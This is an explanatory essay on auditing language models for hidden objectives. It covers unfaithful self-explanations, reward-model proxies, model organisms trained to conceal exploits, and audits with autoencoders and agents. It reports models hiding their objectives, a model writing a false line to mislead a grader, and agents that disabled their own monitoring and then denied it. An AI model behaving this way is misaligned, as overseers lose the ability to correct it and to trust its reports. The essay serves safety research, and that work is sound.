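Both cases occurred in their tests. Models trained to hide a secret word revealed it mostly at the start of a reply, so wider windows recovered it less often. In another test, Qwen3 8B had to look up facts with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Signs of the invention were spread about evenly through the invented passage. Detection improved as the window grew, then declined once the window was longer than the passage.

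Bazzani and Mossing also trained an autoencoder on a mixture of single activations and averages over 4 to 256 tokens. With wide windows, it recovered the secret word more often than an autoencoder trained only on single tokens. When describing single tokens, it did about as well or better on most tests. Training on the mixture reduces the loss from averaging but doesn't remove it. The best window width still depends on what an auditor is looking for, which the auditor may not know in advance.

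### A coarse account that opens up

An obvious solution is to give readers a short account and let them open up the parts that matter. Averaged activations show how this could work. An auditor could start with the 40 descriptions of 256-token windows and divide any suspicious window into four, then divide the most suspicious quarter again, and continue down to single tokens. Following one window all the way down would take

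4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16

further descriptions, so the total would be 56 instead of 10,240.

The method works only if the coarse account shows where to look. A secret word that appears at one token would be faintest in the widest window, so the auditor would have no reason to examine that window more closely. A one-sentence explanation can fail in the same way. If the hospital's model cites the normal ECG, that sentence gives the doctor no reason to ask about the length of the note.

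Reading the detailed account only when the stakes seem high has a related weakness. A doctor might ask for more detail whenever the model rated a patient "high risk", but the most dangerous mistake would be to rate a seriously ill patient "low risk". That case would look routine, so the doctor would read only the short account.

The hospital should therefore also open some cases at random. As with the agreed test, it would need about 300 cases to be reasonably sure of catching a failure that occurs 1% of the time. Investigating them would cost a few hundred dollars at CHIVE's prices, while a specialist spending a day on each case would need more than a year. The cheaper investigations would miss some causes, so the hospital would need more than 300 cases to reach the same confidence.

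Schröppel's clickable steps resemble this proposal, and they did not make readers more accurate. But those readers saw the whole solution from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether people know when to ask for more detail. A better trial would use models with planted causes of behaviour, so that the researchers would know the right explanation. One group of readers would get only a short account, another the full account, and a third a short account they could expand. All three groups would have the same amount of time. They would then predict the model's behaviour on new inputs where the planted cause mattered.

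In some cases the short account should hint at the cause, and in others it should omit the cause but still look complete. The proposal would succeed if readers who could open the account predicted clearly better than both other groups, including in the cases without a hint, and almost as well as specialists with unlimited time. Researchers should also record which parts people opened and how confident they were. If people were just as confident when they had missed the cause, the option to look deeper would be falsely reassuring them.

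## How an unfaithful explanation can hide an unintended objective

In the hospital example, an unfaithful explanation misled a doctor about one rating. Such an explanation could do more harm by hiding a model's objective, because the objective affects what the model does in situations nobody has tested. Safety researchers want explanations to reveal any objective that training has produced by mistake, but the same training also shapes what the model writes about itself.

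### Good behaviour that fits several objectives

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's ratings to predict how they would rate an answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. This can hide an unintended objective in six steps:

1. The reward model makes mistakes. It might, for example, give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate.
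2. Two objectives can therefore earn high scores. One is to help the user, and the other is to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The second is a proxy for what the developers want.
3. Both objectives lead to the same answers except where the reward model is wrong, and the developers don't know all the places where it is wrong.
4. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't show which objective the model has, so the developers look for an explanation that does.
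5. If the model writes that explanation, evaluators have probably rated similar text during training. They will prefer "chocolate suits this dish" to "answers with chocolate score well".
6. A model with either objective can therefore learn to give the first explanation, which is true for one model and false for the other.

This can happen even if the model isn't plotting against anyone. The fifth step is the weakest because it doesn't apply equally to every kind of explanation. It applies most clearly to reasons given in the final answer, which evaluators see and score. It applies less to written reasoning, which developers usually don't reward directly, and less still to explanations from a separate tool that reads the model's activations.

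Some evidence supports the fifth step. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on shortcuts, such as hints in a prompt, without a matching increase in how often they disclose this. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes reward hacking in explanations themselves and proposes reducing it by measuring what caused the answer. However, Mayne and colleagues compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from different stages of training, and their results suggest that its explanations may have become more faithful during the later stages.

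### What an explainer's silence is worth

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model pursues a proxy. They consult an explainer, which could be the model itself or a separate tool, and it reports nothing suspicious. How much this should reassure them depends on how often the explainer would have revealed a proxy if there were one. If it never accuses an innocent model, then

P(proxy | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

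where p is the initial probability of a proxy and d is the chance that the explainer would reveal it. For an explainer that reveals a proxy 80% of the time, this gives

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

For one that reveals it only 5% of the time, it gives

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%

When an explanation mentions no unintended objective, that removes most of the concern if it came from the first explainer but almost none if it came from the second. Both explainers could give the same reassuring account, so developers who mistook the second for the first would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

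Asking again may not help. If the weaker explainer had an independent 5% chance of revealing the proxy in each answer, ten answers that didn't mention it would lower the probability that the model is pursuing it to about 6%. But a model that has learned one standard account of itself will probably repeat it ten times, which would leave the probability close to 9.5%.

False positives also matter. If the better explainer reported a proxy in 20% of models without one, a positive report would raise the probability of a proxy from 10% to only about 31%. Developers would then need other evidence before retraining or withdrawing the model.

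Nobody can measure d on models whose objectives are unknown, so researchers plant an objective in a model and count how often an explainer finds it.

### Concealment and inability

A model describing itself may fail to reveal an objective for two reasons. It may be unable to report the objective because its training never connected the computation behind its behaviour to its descriptions of itself. Or it may have the information but conceal it by giving a different account, because training discouraged disclosure.

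The formula treats a general inability to report and concealment alike, since a model's silence is weak evidence if it would have been silent anyway. But they differ in what developers can learn from other tests. A general inability to report should also show up on harmless subjects, so tests of ordinary explanations give some idea of d. Concealment may affect only what evaluators dislike, so a model could explain its medical predictions well and still say nothing about an objective that its developers would want to remove.

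Most of the unfaithfulness that researchers have measured looks like inability. Mayne and colleagues calculated how much more often explanations were highly misleading when a particular feature of the input changed:

relative risk = P(misleading | feature changed) / P(misleading | feature unchanged)

A value of 1 means that changing the feature made no difference. For income predictions, values were raised for education and occupation but not for sex, race or age, which a model trained to appear unbiased would be most likely to hide. For predictions of whether breast cancer would return, the value was 1.83 for radiation therapy but about 1 for the tumour's degree of malignancy, which influenced the predictions most. Concealment can't easily explain why a model would describe its use of malignancy better than its use of radiation therapy.

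Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 also looks like inability, because evaluators would hardly object to the true method. GPT-4o's silence about wealth in the bake sale question is a better candidate for concealment, because Matton and colleagues suspected that safety training had produced it. Mayne and colleagues' results are good evidence that inability is common, but their tasks gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results don't show that concealment would be rare in a model whose training had rewarded it.

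### A model trained to exploit its reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It is a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods of finding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training:

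1. The model read synthetic documents about an invented research paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but another was an aversion to advising users to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing that it was doing so.

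Marks and colleagues found that the model also exploited the other five biases. This is good evidence that it had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, because we would not expect a model that had only learned 47 separate habits to exploit them.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. One way to find clues was to look for sparse autoencoder features connected with reward models. Another was to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) explain in *AuditBench* that a model may then reveal things it has learned to hide only when it writes as the assistant.

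The result shows that people can find a concealed objective, but the people in this case had unusual help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in earlier audits of this model depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained documents about the biases that the model exploited. If an objective arose by accident, the training data would probably contain no such documents.

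### Finding the objective without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026, replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original study. The agent could talk to the audited model and, in different versions of the test, search the model's training data, inspect features from a sparse autoencoder or read descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder. To succeed, it had to not only list the model's odd behaviours but also establish that the model had learned that they exploited documented errors of reward models.

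Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that the model had added chocolate, and read in the tool's descriptions of the activations that this was a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual behaviours, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea connecting them. The researchers had trained both tools on general text that did not include the invented documents.

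The natural-language autoencoder helped in only some versions of the test. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. When agents could search only the data from the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder was more of a distraction. Agents did worse when they could search all the training data, because they tended to look for the cause in the later stages. The autoencoder did help in that version.

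The researchers also had earlier work to guide them, which a real auditor would lack. They took activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where that work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often produced text that mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could try several layers, but would have no obvious way to tell which one gave the most important information.

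Meeting the test for success is also slightly different from finding an objective, because a model could know that reward models favour chocolate and still add it because it suits the recipe. The training of the model studied here makes that innocent explanation unlikely. For a model with an unknown objective, auditors would still have to show that the knowledge affected the behaviour, for example by altering the internal state that represents the knowledge and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

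### Fifty-six models that rarely confess

Auditing one model gives little evidence of how often audits succeed, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, are little more than habits, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, are closer to hidden aims. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from documents describing it.

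Many of the models confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used an automated system to extract confessions and had a language model rewrite the responses to remove anything revealing. The researchers then trained all the models on the rewritten responses, and for half of them the training also penalized the original confessions. Confessions became much rarer, but every model still showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did.

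This is direct evidence that training can stop a model from describing its behaviour truthfully without removing the behaviour. The researchers produced this effect deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training causes it.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

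| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

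The three best tools don't read activations. Whether tools that use the model's internals helped depended on how the model had been trained. For models that had learned from documents and had not been through the stricter training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate hardly changed. Where training had penalized confessions, the tools made the agent slightly worse.

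The agent's success varied widely between cases. One model expressed scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but when it had the model write user messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested whether the model treated such users differently.

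The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up on this clue. The "honesty" tool often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

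Such results provide rough values for d. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If an audit found nothing, a 10% suspicion would fall to about 5% at the higher success rate and 8% at the lower. These figures are only an illustration, because the benchmark doesn't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a model with no such behaviour. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses.

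### Whether planted flaws are too easy to read

A success rate on planted flaws is useful only if real flaws are about as hard to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give reason to doubt this. They ran a model before and after it learned a flaw on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the flaw, and calculated

difference = activation after training − activation before training

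for each of the first five tokens, averaged over all the texts. When they added this difference to the altered model's activations as it wrote, the output resembled the data that had taught it the flaw. For example, they used a model that had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers. They asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it began to write about a "cozy cat coffee".

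An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are so clear because all the examples used to plant a flaw share a subject. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the traces, although sometimes the model then learned the flaw less well. Ordinary training covers a vast range of subjects, so an objective that arises from it might leave a much fainter trace.

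Flaws that appear more often are easier to find, which complicates comparisons between training methods. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to remove this effect. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

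Even so, the training method greatly affected how often the quirk was identified. When a second model learned a quirk from the first model's outputs, an investigator using an activation oracle identified it 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained in the other ways. The rate was 10.8% for models trained with the most realistic of the seven methods, which altered part of a model's original training data instead of adding a separate training stage afterwards.

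Szablewski and colleagues also found that adding unrelated data doesn't reliably make a quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding the data substantially reduced accuracy in two, increased it in two and made little difference in four. The best results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. A developer may have earlier versions of its own model, but they will differ from the final one in many ways unrelated to a hidden objective.

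These models had only about a billion weights, so the percentages probably don't apply to leading models. But the experiment shows that a tool's score can depend as much on how researchers planted a flaw as on how good the tool is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that the model reliably shows the flaw, that it keeps its other abilities, and that its text and activations still look natural. It splits these three checks into five measurements and lists Marks and colleagues as reporting only one, how often the model showed the target behaviour.

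The criticism weakens the evidence from good results more than from bad ones, because a tool that can't find an unusually easy-to-read flaw probably won't find a subtler one. But planted flaws can also be harder to find in one respect. Researchers trained the 56 Llama models not to confess, while a model that acquired an objective by accident might reveal it when asked.

### Evidence from models in development

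Some evidence comes from models in which nobody had planted a flaw. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers examined a training transcript in which the model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a natural-language autoencoder described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

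Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false. The autoencoder adds a motive, which nobody can check directly. A model might also copy a requirement into its script out of habit, without representing a grader at all. The experiment with odd and even numbers gives the autoencoder's account some support, because Claude Opus 4.6 had also responded to an unmentioned reward there, and editing the description of that reward changed its answers. Together, these cases make unspoken reasoning about graders plausible. They don't show that either model had a lasting objective of pleasing graders, since a model could reason this way on one task and not on others.

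In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks in actual use, and that one of them later denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Why training on an explanation can spoil it

If developers penalize a model during training for reasoning that reveals it is exploiting a grader, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the exploit or by no longer mentioning it.

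Suppose a model exploits its grader in 20 of 100 answers and admits it in 16 of them. After training, the developers see only one admission. Two very different models would give this result:

| | Exploits | Admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| After training, if the model mostly stops | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| After training, if it mostly stops admitting it | 20 | 1 | 5% |

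The developers can't tell the last two rows apart by reading the reasoning. In the last row, training has reduced how often the explainer reveals the problem from 80% of the time to 5%. Even in the better case, admissions have become a less reliable sign of exploits, because most of the remaining exploits are ones the model never admitted. The AuditBench models are a useful warning because their behaviour survived training that penalized or replaced confessions.

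As Anwar and colleagues warned, interpretability tools can lose their value in the same way if developers train against them. Developers can guard against this by keeping at least one method out of training and using it only for checking. But this protection weakens if they keep changing the model until it passes that check.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first trained models to admit when a cue in the prompt had influenced their answers. They then used reinforcement learning that gave a high reward for following such cues. The models still exploited the cues, but they usually admitted it, whereas models without the earlier training mostly did not. The earlier training therefore made reward hacking easier to detect, but not less common.

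Rewarding true admissions is a better use of explanations than punishing what they reveal, but developers have to know which admissions are true. They can test an admission about a planted cue by removing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes. They can't do this for an objective they haven't thought of. Hase and Potts's models learned to report planted hints but improved very little on other questions, so a habit of admitting to cues might not extend to admitting a hidden objective. Rewarding every admission wouldn't solve this either, because a model could learn to confess to things it hadn't done.

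Even developers who understand the danger may not avoid it. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the problems Anthropic disclosed, that the company had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". This exposure makes the absence of suspicious reasoning weaker evidence that the models have no unintended objective, though it doesn't prove that they learned to hide anything.

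### What developers can now rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It supports this with four claims, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, its training of the current models, and its tests of them. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

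These four claims all partly depend on how often Anthropic's methods would detect a hidden objective, which is unknown. A clean record with earlier models, for instance, adds little reassurance if the methods would usually have missed one, however many models the record covers. The experiments with harmful training can help estimate this detection rate, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

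METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change.

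A review of this kind can check whether Anthropic's argument holds together, but it can't measure how often Anthropic's audits would find a hidden objective. The argument also relies on Anthropic's claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that, if they did have unknown pervasive misalignment, its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Its case for safety therefore rests partly on what its models can't yet do. That part will weaken as models become more capable, and developers will then depend more on showing that their audits would find an unintended objective that nobody planted.
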